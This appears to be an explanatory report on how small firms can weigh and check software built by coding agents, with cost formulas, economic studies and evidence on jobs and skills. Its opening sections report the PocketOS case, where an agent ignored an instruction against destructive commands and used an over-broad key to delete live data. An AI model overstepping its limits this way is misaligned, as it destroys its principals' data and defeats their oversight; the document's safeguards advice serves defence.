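The two companies describe the key differently. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, says that PocketOS created it to add and remove web domains and had "no idea" that it could also delete live data. The trade-press report claims that Railway offered no narrower permissions for this type of key. Abdelwahab, however, lists four levels of access, the broadest of which is a key to the whole account. These descriptions could both be accurate if the tool that made the key did not offer the narrower levels. Either way, the key allowed far more than managing domains required.

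The reason for the deletion is the least well-supported part of the story. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and had not checked. Landymore notes that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, which is weak evidence, though such a guess is plausible.

Crane runs a software company, so he is not a typical non-expert owner. He had a test copy, used one of the strongest models of the time and, by his account, had given it explicit safety rules. A hire firm might have none of these. But an owner whose app builder keeps development and live data apart might have better separation than PocketOS did, without having arranged it.

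### Limits that the agent cannot lift

PocketOS had instructed its agent never to run destructive commands without approval, according to the trade-press report. The agent could ignore that instruction, but a key without permission to delete would have blocked deletions anyway.

The test copy at PocketOS did not contain the damage because the agent found a key in it that worked on everything, including the live system. The hire firm's test copy should therefore have its own account, its own keys and invented customer records, with nothing in it that gives access to the live system. The owner can ask whoever sets it up to show that a login from the test copy does not work on the live database.

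Keys should allow only what the job requires. An agent that has to change the firm's web address needs a key that can do only that, and the owner can cancel the key afterwards. Command-line agents need particular care because they can often read other files on the same computer, including saved keys. Running the agent on a separate computer, or at least in a separate user account without the firm's passwords, reduces what it can find. An owner who cannot tell what a key permits can ask the company that issued it, which is a better source than the agent.

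Blocking particular commands would be less reliable. The PocketOS agent deleted data through an ordinary web request, which a filter for the usual database commands could have let through.

Backups need to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, preferably with a different company and under a different login. The firm can lose anything recorded since the newest copy. With 300 bookings a month, a daily backup would put about ten bookings at risk, compared with about 900 for a copy three months old. The firm should also keep several older copies, because an agent might overwrite some addresses in March without anyone noticing until May. A backup that nobody has ever restored may turn out to be empty or unreadable, so the firm should practise restoring one to the test copy.

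A person should have to confirm the most serious actions through a channel that the agent cannot operate, such as a code that the bank or hosting company sends to the owner's phone. A question in the chat is weaker, since the agent decides whether to ask it. Confirmation also loses its value if the owner has to approve fifty harmless requests a day, because they will then approve a harmful one out of habit. The hire firm could reserve confirmation for publishing the app, deleting live data, spending money and sending messages to customers.

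A delay before deletion becomes final can help when prevention fails. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletion requests from programs now have the same 48-hour delay as those made on its website. That would probably have spared PocketOS most of the crisis. It would help less if an agent deleted the hire firm's data at six on a Friday evening and nobody looked until Monday, after the 48 hours had passed. The delay applies only to deletions of whole volumes, so it would not restore a customer's old phone number after an agent replaced it with a wrong one.

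### A check for each of the five rules

No single method covers the hire firm's whole list. The owner can do most of the checks below, but would need help to set up some of the limits.

| Rule | Check or limit | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Prices include tax | Replay old bookings with prices worked out by hand, and compare the calendar, invoice and receipt | Combinations that never occurred in the old bookings, and any mistake in the owner's own understanding of the tax |
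| Never book one item twice for the same dates | Try overlapping dates from the calendar and by typing, on two devices at once; have an expert make the database itself refuse overlaps | Items entered under two names, and bookings taken by phone that nobody enters |
| Only the manager may issue refunds | Try a refund from an employee's login; have an expert send the refund command directly; if the payment company allows it, give the app a key that cannot issue refunds, so that the manager issues them in the payment company's own system | New ways to refund that the agent adds after the review, and employees who know the manager's password |
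| Do not change live customer records | Keep the agent on a test copy with no key to the live database; keep backups elsewhere | Faults in the published app that damage records when staff use it normally |
| Ask before adding a paid service | Give the agent no payment details, and have the bank require the owner's approval for new charges | Higher usage of a service that the owner has already approved, and free trials that need no card at first |

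The refund row shows why an acceptance test sometimes needs to be backed by a limit. If the app's key does not permit refunds, the app cannot issue them even if the agent only hid the button and left the command open. The manager then has to issue refunds through a second website, which is a nuisance but may be acceptable for a firm that issues few.

The app could follow all five rules and still let a stranger read customers' addresses, because none of the rules mentions privacy. It could also delete old invoices when the owner removes a worn-out digger from the app, or be impossible to use without a mouse. An expert may find such faults unprompted, but if the owner adds "customers can see only their own bookings" to the list, the agent can build to that rule, the expert can try to break it, and anyone with two customer logins can test it.

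## What checking costs and when delegation pays

These checks all take time or money. The owner of the hire firm could spend days comparing invoices and making test bookings, and an expert charges by the hour. The agent's fee is much smaller than a developer's, but each check uses up part of that saving. If the owner skips the checks, the firm pays for whatever goes wrong.

### A model with seven quantities

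The owner can set these costs against each other in one formula:

Net value = B − a − v − p·d·r − p·(1 − d)·L

The result is how much the firm saves, on average, by using the agent instead of the alternative. The figures in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Hire firm's app |
|---|---|---|
| B | Price of the alternative, such as a hired developer | $8,000 |
| a | Cost of the agent | $200 |
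| v | Cost of checking, here 30 hours of the owner's time at $50 | $1,500 |
| p | Chance of a departure that matters | 0.4 |
| d | Share of such departures that the checks catch | 0.5 |
| r | Cost of repairing one that the owner catches | $300 |
| L | Loss from one that the owner misses | $10,000 |

The firm has a 20% chance of catching a departure and paying $300 to repair it, an expected cost of $60. It also has a 20% chance of missing one and losing $10,000, an expected cost of $2,000. The net value is therefore $8,000 − $200 − $1,500 − $60 − $2,000, or $4,240. Without any checks it would be $3,800, so 30 hours of testing leave the firm only $440 better off.

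If an expert reviews the app for $1,200 and this raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.9, the average loss from missed departures falls from $2,000 to $400, while the average repair bill rises from $60 to $108. After the fee, the net value rises by $352 to $4,592.

In general, an extra check is worth its price if

p × (increase in d) × (L − r) > cost of the check

For the expert's review, this means 0.16 × (*L* − 300) > 1,200, so the review pays only if *L* exceeds $7,800. The owner's 30 hours have the same break-even point because, in this example, the owner's time and the expert's review cost the same per percentage point of *d*.

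The formula does not account for apps with several serious departures or for a hired developer's mistakes. If the developer's version would cause $1,000 of hidden losses on average, the true cost of hiring the developer is $9,000.

### A label printer and a payment system

Now suppose the owner wants a program to print address labels for a single mailing. Addressing the mailing by hand would cost $300 in staff time, the agent costs $10, and a mistake means reprinting the labels for $100. If *p* is still 0.4, the program is worth $250 without any checks. Perfect checks could save at most $40 on average, so it makes sense only to glance at the first sheet of labels.

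If a payment system matched the booking app except that a missed departure would cost $100,000, the net value would be −$13,760 with only the owner's checks and $992 with the expert's review. That small gain depends on the expert raising *d* to at least 0.875. At 0.8, the firm would be about $3,000 better off hiring the developer.

The owner can also reduce *L*. If the payment company's daily limit on refunds cut the largest possible loss to $10,000, the reviewed system would be worth $4,592 again. Such a limit is especially useful to someone who cannot judge code, because it works even if nobody knows how likely a fault is.

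Averages can also hide a risk that a small firm cannot afford. The formula counts a 4% chance of losing $100,000 as a cost of $4,000, but the firm will lose either nothing or the full amount. If losing $100,000 would close the firm, the owner may reasonably turn down the payment system even when its net value is positive.

### When the owner has to guess

An owner who cannot read code will have trouble estimating *p* and *d*, and a wrong guess can reverse the decision about the review. In the table, the expert raises *d* to 0.9 in every case and a missed departure costs $10,000.

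| What the owner believes | What is true | Expected gain from the review | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious departure has a 10% chance | It has a 40% chance | −$812 | $352 |
| The owner's tests catch 80% | They catch 30% | −$812 | $1,128 |

In the second row, the review is valuable because the owner's tests are poor, but the owner turns it down because those tests seem so good.

The failure rates from developers' sessions cannot be used as *p*, because none of them measures the chance of a $10,000 mistake in a booking app.

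The 0.9 for the expert's review may also be too high. If the expert finds 60–65% of defects, as in the old estimate for formal inspection, independently of the owner's tests, *d* rises only to about 0.81. The review then saves the firm about $1,210, which is almost exactly its price.

One expert review can still give the owner a rough estimate of their own *d*. If the expert finds ten serious faults and the owner had already found four of them, the owner's tests may catch around 40% of serious faults. An expert who reads code tends to find faults that are hard to see on the screen, so this estimate is probably too low for visible faults such as wrong prices.

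Wrong guesses matter far more for the payment system, where each percentage point added to the chance of missing a departure adds $1,000 to the expected loss, compared with $1 for the labels. The owner can also misjudge which kind of software they have. A label program that logs in to the live customer database could delete it, a much larger loss than a box of labels.

### Economic theories of costly checking

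Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a similar choice. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. The worker also decides how much effort, *s*, to put into checking. In one version of the model, the chance of catching an error is

1 − e^(−αs)

where α measures how good the worker is at spotting errors. Each additional bit of effort catches less than the one before, and a worker with a low α catches little even with a lot of effort. The best choice can also change abruptly. A worker who is only slightly slower than a colleague at doing the task by hand may do best to delegate all of it unchecked, while the colleague delegates nothing.

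In this model, giving AI to a worker who is bad at spotting errors can leave the employer worse off, and a more capable AI can make this more likely. This happens because the worker saves the effort while the employer bears most of the loss. An owner who delegates directly to the AI both saves the effort and bears the loss, so access to AI cannot make them worse off on average if they know the odds. The owner can still be worse off on average if an employee builds the tool, or if the owner overrates the agent, which Huang and colleagues find leads to too much delegation.

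One clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays illustrate how the model could be fitted to real data. The clinician got 17 completely right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI's help got 15 in about two-thirds of the time. Fitting the model to these numbers implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. One person and 38 cases are very weak evidence, but the example shows how a saving in time can hide a loss of accuracy.

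*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) focuses on why checking stays expensive while AI gets cheaper. Its formula for the cost of checking a task multiplies the checker's wage by the time until the result is known, then divides by the checker's relevant experience. A double booking shows up when two builders arrive, but missing tax may not show up until the end of the year. The owner also has years of experience with hire prices and none with permission checks, so they can check a price cheaply but may find it almost impossible to check who can send a refund command.

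Catalini and colleagues predict that when checking is too expensive for a task, firms will find it profitable to use the output unchecked. That is harmless for the labels, but for the payment system, the owner may count only the firm's losses in *L* and leave out those of customers whose card details leak. The theory is plausible here, but the paper has no data to test it, and a small firm doesn't need to assume its much broader predictions about the whole economy.

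Experience may not correct the owner's guesses either. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that in some kinds of work, only an expert can tell whether a result is correct, even after it has been used. An owner who has run an app for a year without noticing a problem may conclude that *p* is low when in fact *d* is low.

### Hiring people whose work the owner cannot judge

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for situations such as hiring someone whose effort the buyer cannot observe. Paying by results is a common remedy. It cannot motivate a coding agent, which receives no pay, but it may help with a freelancer who uses one.

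*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a buyer who pays a contractor a share of the result. The contractor privately chooses which language model to use and how much to spend on it. A fixed cost for checking every result doesn't change the best share to offer, but it may mean that the buyer should not hire anyone. This affects small jobs most, since a $500 check would exceed a $400 saving but take only an eighth of a $4,000 one.

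Paying an expert to review the work raises a similar problem. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) distinguishes goods that buyers can judge by inspecting them, such as clothes, from goods they can judge only by using them, such as wine. With a credence good, such as a car repair, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways sellers can exploit this: doing too little, doing more than the buyer needs, or charging for work they never did.

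A code review fits this description. The owner cannot tell whether an expert who reports "no serious problems" looked carefully, or whether one who recommends rebuilding the whole app is right. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss remedies from other trades, such as asking a mechanic for the replaced part, insisting on a warranty, and having different people diagnose the problem and sell the treatment. The hire firm could pay a flat fee for a list of faults, ask for a way to reproduce each one on the test copy, and tell the reviewer in advance that someone else will do the repairs. Using someone else for the repairs removes the reviewer's incentive to invent work, although that person will charge for the time it takes to understand the app again. It does little to prevent a careless review, and few freelancers will accept liability for faults they miss.

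### Review queues at software companies

On some professional software teams, agents already write code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

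By April 2026, active developers at one company submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. The study's main estimate of the gain from AI is lower, at 1.46 times, because it excludes changes that affected everyone at the company. Total volume grew 3.1 times as large while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times as large, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company kept up mostly by having people review a smaller share of the code.

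| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is mildly reassuring, but people reverse only the mistakes they notice, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out a loss of quality. In the formula's terms, the company held down *v*, and nobody measured what happened to *d*. Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

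The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so these gains are probably near the upper end of what a firm can expect. Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes reviewer fatigue and reviews that are shallow or skipped, and quotes one company's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

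*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens to the extra code developers produce with AI tools. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they adopted the tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, the number of saved changes rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of released versions by 30%.

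Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for unattended agents, which cannot release software directly. Without those agents, saved changes rose by 140%. That is the fairer figure to compare with 30%, and the gap is still large.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that people still do. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which is low and means that one cannot easily replace the other. At that value, if code and human effort start out equally important at one stage of the work, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The human steps include reviewing, deciding what to release and preparing it for users,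 so the study does not show how much of the gap comes from checking.

Neither study included non-expert owners. At the hire firm, one person is both the customer and the only reviewer, so the queue could be worse than at a software company, or it could disappear because the owner publishes whatever the agent delivers.

### The cost of later changes

The $4,240 saving applies only to the first version of the app. If the owner asks for one change a month, and each costs $50 for the agent and $300 of the owner's time to repeat the tests, a year of changes costs $4,200, which is nearly the whole saving. A developer would charge for changes too, so the owner should compare the total cost of using the agent with that of hiring a developer for as long as the firm expects to use the app.

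Changes may also become less likely to succeed if the agent builds on its own mistakes. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three successive changes from 50 open-source projects. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code the agent had produced in the earlier steps. The agents could not see the tests and began each task in a new session.

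Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When the researchers also required everything from the earlier steps to keep working, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

Almost all of this loss came from faults in the code the agents started with. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's starting code failed tests from an earlier step, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the starting code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' code is no harder to build on than developers' code, as long as it works.

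This makes the owner's list of acceptance tests more valuable than the formula implies. Repeating the tests after a change catches faults in that change and gives the next one a sound starting point. The agents in the experiment never learned which hidden tests they had failed, but the owner can report a failed booking and have it fixed before asking for anything new.

Evidence from real projects is mixed. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) examined 3,238 saved changes and found that AI-written files received less maintenance than human-written ones. The AI-written files may have been better, or nobody may have been looking after them. Human developers did about 83% of the maintenance on the AI-written files, and the hire firm has no developer to do this work.

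*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study of 304,362 AI-generated changes, which introduced about 485,000 problems. Of the problems tracked, 24.2% were still present in the latest version. Most were signs of untidy structure, which may never affect a user. However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. None of this work gives a dollar cost, so an owner has no published figure for the yearly upkeep of an app like this one.

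### When the alternative is no software

Many small firms would never pay $8,000 for a booking app. Their alternative is the spreadsheet, so *B* should be what the app is worth to the firm. If the app saves the manager three hours a week at $30 an hour, it is worth $4,680 in the first year. The agent, both kinds of checking, the repairs and the missed departures cost $3,408 on average, which leaves the firm $1,272 ahead, not counting the cost of any later changes.

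The spreadsheet also has faults. If staff already double-book a digger every few months, the owner should count only the harm the app would add. A flawed app can therefore be a sensible choice, particularly when a mistake can be settled with an apology and a discount. The argument is weaker for the payment system, because a firm that takes cards on the payment company's own terminal already has a safer option.

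Statistics on released software provide little information about tools that firms build for internal use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use, which might suggest that much of the new software is worthless. Their figures do not cover internal tools, such as an app that ten people at a hire firm open every morning.

If agents improved, owners could reasonably check less, except where a mistake would be very expensive. If *p* fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the expert's review would pay for itself only when a missed departure cost more than $30,300. On the payment system, dropping all the checks would raise the chance of a missed departure from 4% to 20%, even if *p* halved to 0.2.

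But a lower *p* may not help if the remaining departures are harder to notice, and the growing share of broken rules in the developers' logs suggests they could be. If *p* fell from 0.4 to 0.3 but the owner caught only 30% of serious departures instead of 50%, the chance of missing one would rise from 20% to 21%, leaving the firm slightly worse off.

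## Which workers and skills small firms need

Even with a better agent, somebody at the hire firm has to recognise a wrong weekend price, keep the backup password and decide when to pay for a review. Whether the firm needs more or less technical help depends partly on whether the agent does work that a contractor or employee would have done, or builds software that the firm would never have paid for. Either way, the owner has to spend time on the software, and the firm may later need someone to review or repair it. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from firms much larger than a ten-person hire business.

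### How many small firms use AI

The best US figures on AI use by firm size come from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. During those months, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The writer Dror Poleg's dashboard of the same survey shows a similar gap in August, when about one-fifth of the smallest firms and more than one-third of the largest used AI.

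The survey asks about AI "in any business function", so it counts a firm that drafts its adverts with a chatbot the same as one whose owner builds an app with Replit. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among firms that use AI, 52% use it for sales and marketing, the most common function, and 41% use it for IT. The share of small firms that use coding agents is therefore probably well below the overall rate of AI use.

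The survey covers only businesses with employees, and about one in ten sampled businesses replied. It can also miss informal use. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, but workers in 23% of firms used it for some of their tasks. An employee at the hire firm could build a small tool with an agent without the owner thinking of the firm as an AI user.

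The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 5.7% of US firms had posted at least one AI-related job by November 2025. Among the third of firms with the fewest adverts, the share was 1.3%. This measure exaggerates the difference in AI use, because firms that post fewer adverts have fewer chances to mention AI. An owner may also use an agent to avoid hiring anyone, and job adverts would not show that use.

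Records from AI companies cover even larger firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for whole workplaces, with US public companies. The median adopter had 2,934 employees. The median non-adopter had 424, still about 40 times as many as the hire firm. The researchers caution that their results do not establish how adoption varies among small private firms.

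### Work that a contractor or employee would have done

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, looked for firms that had replaced freelancers with AI. He used records from Ramp, the expense-management company where he works, to follow firms that had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the firms that had spent money there in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing in the same quarter of 2025. The share of these firms' spending that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

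Some of this fall would have happened without AI. A firm that bought a logo in 2022 may not need another in 2025, and because Stevens selected firms that were already buying from the marketplaces, new customers could not make up for those who left. AI spending also rose by more than five times as much as marketplace spending fell, so most of the increase must have paid for something other than replacing these freelancers.

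To isolate the effect of AI, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on the marketplaces with firms that had hardly used them. Among the heaviest users, each $1 drop in spending on freelancers came with a $0.03 rise in spending on AI. In the next group, the rise was $0.30. He describes the first result as a 20- to 25-fold saving, although $1 for $0.03 would be 33-fold. He also notes that the comparison may be flawed because the heaviest users had spent significantly more in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and their spending may already have been falling.

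The ratio leaves out the time spent by whoever now does the work inside the firm. At three cents per dollar, an agent could replace the hire firm's $8,000 developer for $240. The owner's 30 hours of checking, at $50 an hour, would raise the cost to $1,740, or 22 cents per dollar. Adding the $1,200 expert review would raise it to 37 cents. The firm would still save money, but far less than one would estimate from the spending records.

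Stevens's figures also combine every kind of freelance work, from translation to programming. He cites earlier research that found large declines in job postings for writing, coding and image creation. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026*, however, claims that vibe coding has "not replaced the need to hire freelancers for web design and development". Upwork earns money when firms hire freelancers, and its claim would be true even if firms hired half as many as before.

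There is less evidence that firms are replacing employees. Bonney and colleagues found that two-thirds of firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and that AI had reduced employment in only 2% of firms. A firm that stops hiring a freelance web developer would not be counted in that 2%, because a freelancer is not an employee.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp's records to workforce data for 21,559 US firms. Firms that spent the most on AI grew their employment by roughly 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. A growing firm can more easily afford AI, so the spending may not have caused the growth. Firms that spent little showed no statistically significant change, and an owner who pays for one agent subscription probably resembles them.

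### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of job losses concerns young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as programming. According to Stevens's summary of the 2025 version of this research, which used payroll records, employment of early-career workers in these occupations fell sharply relative to older workers, while employment of experienced workers stayed broadly stable. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

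Remote work could explain part of the gap. People can do many of the jobs most exposed to AI from home, and employers may hesitate to hire beginners they can't train in person. If so, young people would have lost ground in these occupations even without AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers sent eight or nine more ChatGPT messages a week than the average user at the same firm. This doesn't settle whether AI caused the gap, because a beginner might send those messages to learn the job or to do work that would once have employed a second beginner.

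Whatever its cause, we can infer little from the gap about the hire firm, which has no junior programmer to replace. The gap could still affect the firm indirectly in two ways, though both are speculative. Young programmers who cannot find a job may offer cheap freelance reviews, although they have little practice judging other people's code. And if firms train fewer beginners now, there may be fewer experienced reviewers in ten years.

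### Software that would not otherwise exist

An owner who uses an agent but could never have afforded a developer does not take work from anyone. The software these owners make is hard to count because it usually stays inside the firm. The closest evidence is on who uses coding agents and how much work they give them.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis done for OpenAI, reports that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Even so, fewer than 1% of active users with personal OpenAI accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those on business plans. The owner of a ten-person firm could be in either group, depending on their subscription.

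OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes non-developers as the fastest-growing group of users. The Next Web reports that their number has grown 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on business accounts since August 2025. It also notes that every statistic comes from OpenAI, which sells the product.

Johnston and colleagues classified users as developers or non-developers by what they asked for, whatever their training. They had a model label each request and gave each user their most common label, so anyone who mostly asked for software work became a "developer". An owner who spent a month having Codex build a booking app would count as a developer, while a programmer who used it mainly to write memos would not. The growth among non-developers is mostly in documents, spreadsheets and personal projects, and owners who build software are counted with the developers rather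 than shown separately.

The study also measured how much work people delegate. In December 2025, 2.1% of a sample of individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. These times are a model's rough estimates based on the requests. Users tended to make their largest requests first, and were more than twice as likely to request over an hour's work in the opening message of a conversation as in the fourth. The hire firm's owner, who types one paragraph and expects an app, fits this pattern. But the data do not show whether the apps worked, or whether the users would otherwise have paid someone to build them.

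### Paying for review and repair

Freelance platforms report growing demand for people to fix AI-generated work. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* cites figures the platforms gave to the *Guardian*. Listings for such work on Freelancer.com rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, for a total of 10,760 worldwide. Upwork reported a 70% increase over a year. The listings cover AI-generated work of all kinds, so the number that involve software is unknown. Both companies also benefit from the impression that firms still need freelancers.

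The article also reports that small companies build a first version with AI and then run into problems they cannot fix. Freelancers complain that these clients offer too little for repairs, which can take as much work as starting again, and some freelancers refuse the jobs. This affects the hire firm's calculation, which assumed a $300 repair bill for each serious departure the owner catches. If each one instead required an $8,000 rebuild, the expected cost of repairs would rise from $60 to $1,600, and the net value of using the agent would fall from $4,240 to $2,700.

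Evidence from people who sell repairs is weak. 404 Media's *The Software Engineers Paid to Fix Vibe Coded Messes* describes freelancers and companies in this business, but the reporter could not confirm that some self-described "vibe coding cleanup specialists" on LinkedIn earned anything from it. KUOW, a Seattle radio station, quotes an executive at a software company who claims to have 20 or 30 large contracts lined up. One is for a national hospital chain whose previous contractor generated the code with AI. If his account is right, an owner can pay a professional and still receive agent-written code that nobody has checked. Before hiring a developer, the owner could ask which parts an agent will write and who will test them.

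Some firms may want someone to run the agent for them. 9am.works, a blog for freelancers, reports Fiverr's own figures on buyers' searches. Searches for "Claude Code" rose by 938% and searches for vibe coding by 61% between May to October 2025 and the following six months. The blog cautions that searches are not orders, and that a small category can grow by 900% and remain small.

Repair is also different from a review that an owner might buy before anything goes wrong. The closest figure for such reviews is a 9% rise in demand for quality-assurance testing, from a 2025 Upwork announcement reposted by HRTech Edge. That is much less than the 70% for repairs, although the periods and categories differ. Owners may mostly pay for help after a failure, since an owner who cannot see a fault has no obvious reason to call anyone.

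A thorough review can require considerable expertise. In Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), a researcher named Hall describes having an agent update an old paper with new data. The agent ran the analyses and drafted a new version with little prompting. Hall then paid a graduate student to audit the work by hand, and the student found that the agent had missed some data and miscoded some of the rest. Hall concluded that the job needed close supervision by someone with doctoral-level training. Building a booking app is different work, but the hire firm's owner would also need someone who already knows where errors tend to occur.

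### The owner's own time

Employment statistics don't count the hours an owner spends prompting and testing, because those hours add nothing to the payroll. The owner of the hire firm could spend 102 hours on testing over a year, with 30 hours to check the first version and 72 to repeat six hours of tests after each monthly change. That is about two and a half working weeks that the owner can't spend buying diggers or calling builders who have not paid.

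Two studies have measured how AI tools affect professional developers, but neither result can be used to estimate the effect for an owner, who would not have written the code by hand. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and estimated that those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's command-line agent completed about 24% more sets of changes than they would have otherwise. An earlier randomised trial found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, though its older tools may account for some of the difference between the two results.

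The Microsoft study suggests one disadvantage of working alone. An engineer's odds of trying the command-line agent were more than three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager already used it as when none did. Colleagues who work on similar projects may have similar reasons to try a tool, so this does not prove that they learned from each other. Still, the only person who uses an agent at a hire firm has no colleague to ask how to stop it from changing unrelated files.

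### What experienced developers do differently

It is easier to identify the skills an owner lacks by watching people who have them. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience. The observed developers brought their own tasks, ranging from a login system to a card game.

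The developers gave the agent small jobs. The typical developer had it carry out 1.8 steps per prompt, and two with plans of more than 70 steps never had it run more than six at once. The nine developers working within their expertise carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three working on unfamiliar tasks did not always read the code, but they watched what the agent did, tried out the result and stopped it from installing software they did not want. The thirteenth wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar project.

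The three developers working on unfamiliar tasks most resemble a non-expert owner, and parts of their approach do not require reading code. An owner can ask for one screen at a time and refuse an add-on until the agent explains why the app needs it. But these developers also drew on general experience. One used a debugger, a program that pauses software so a developer can inspect it, to find out why the agent's code was not working correctly.

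An owner without technical training could have written the first part of one developer's prompt to a coding agent. In it, the developer asked for a way for users of his app to score a piece of text from 1 to 4 by pointing at it and pressing a number key, and he described where the score should appear on the screen. He then named the data types and functions that the agent should change, listed three steps, and told it to do only the first. An owner could ask the agent to propose the steps but would have trouble telling whether they were right.

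The survey respondents also volunteered which tasks they thought agents were suited to.

| Task | Called it suitable | Called it unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple jobs | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Working with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic or tasks that need domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
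| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

The hire firm's app belongs in several rows because it is a small project, its weekend prices and refund permissions are business logic, and it stores customers' addresses. The agent may produce a good calendar on the first attempt but still get wrong the rules that make it useful to this firm.

The numbers in the table are small because most respondents did not mention most tasks. The researchers recruited respondents through software projects related to AI, so many were enthusiasts, and the models of autumn 2025 are no longer current. Willison's admission that he no longer reads every line suggests that professional habits may have changed too. The study did not test whether developers who controlled their agents more tightly produced better software. Of the 99 respondents, 65 described their own expertise as critical to using agents well,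 but professionals have an obvious interest in believing that.

### Skills inside the firm and outside it

The evidence points to five skills, and the hire firm already has some of them.

Small firms need someone who can state requirements and exceptions clearly. The developers in Huang's study found agents good at following clear plans. Seven respondents complained about how agents performed on vague tasks, and none said they performed well. An employee who serves customers may know the exceptions better than the owner does, and writing them down takes more patience than technical knowledge. The owner still has to decide what the app should do in each case.

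A small firm needs people who know what a correct answer looks like. The owner already knows this for hire prices, and a bookkeeper may know it for tax. The firm will probably have to pay someone who knows it for permission checks.

Several of the observed developers tested more systematically with agents than they had without them. A non-programmer can learn to do much of this testing, as the Bucharest teacher did with her school-trips app. The hard part is to keep looking for failures after the app has passed the obvious tests. An employee who likes finding fault may do this better than the owner, who wants the app finished.

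**Managing access and backups.** The owner has to know which accounts exist, who holds the keys and where the newest backup is. General technical skill does not guarantee this knowledge. PocketOS, a software company, did not know what one of its keys could do. The hire firm could pay someone to set up the accounts and write a one-page list, then have an employee practise restoring a backup twice a year.

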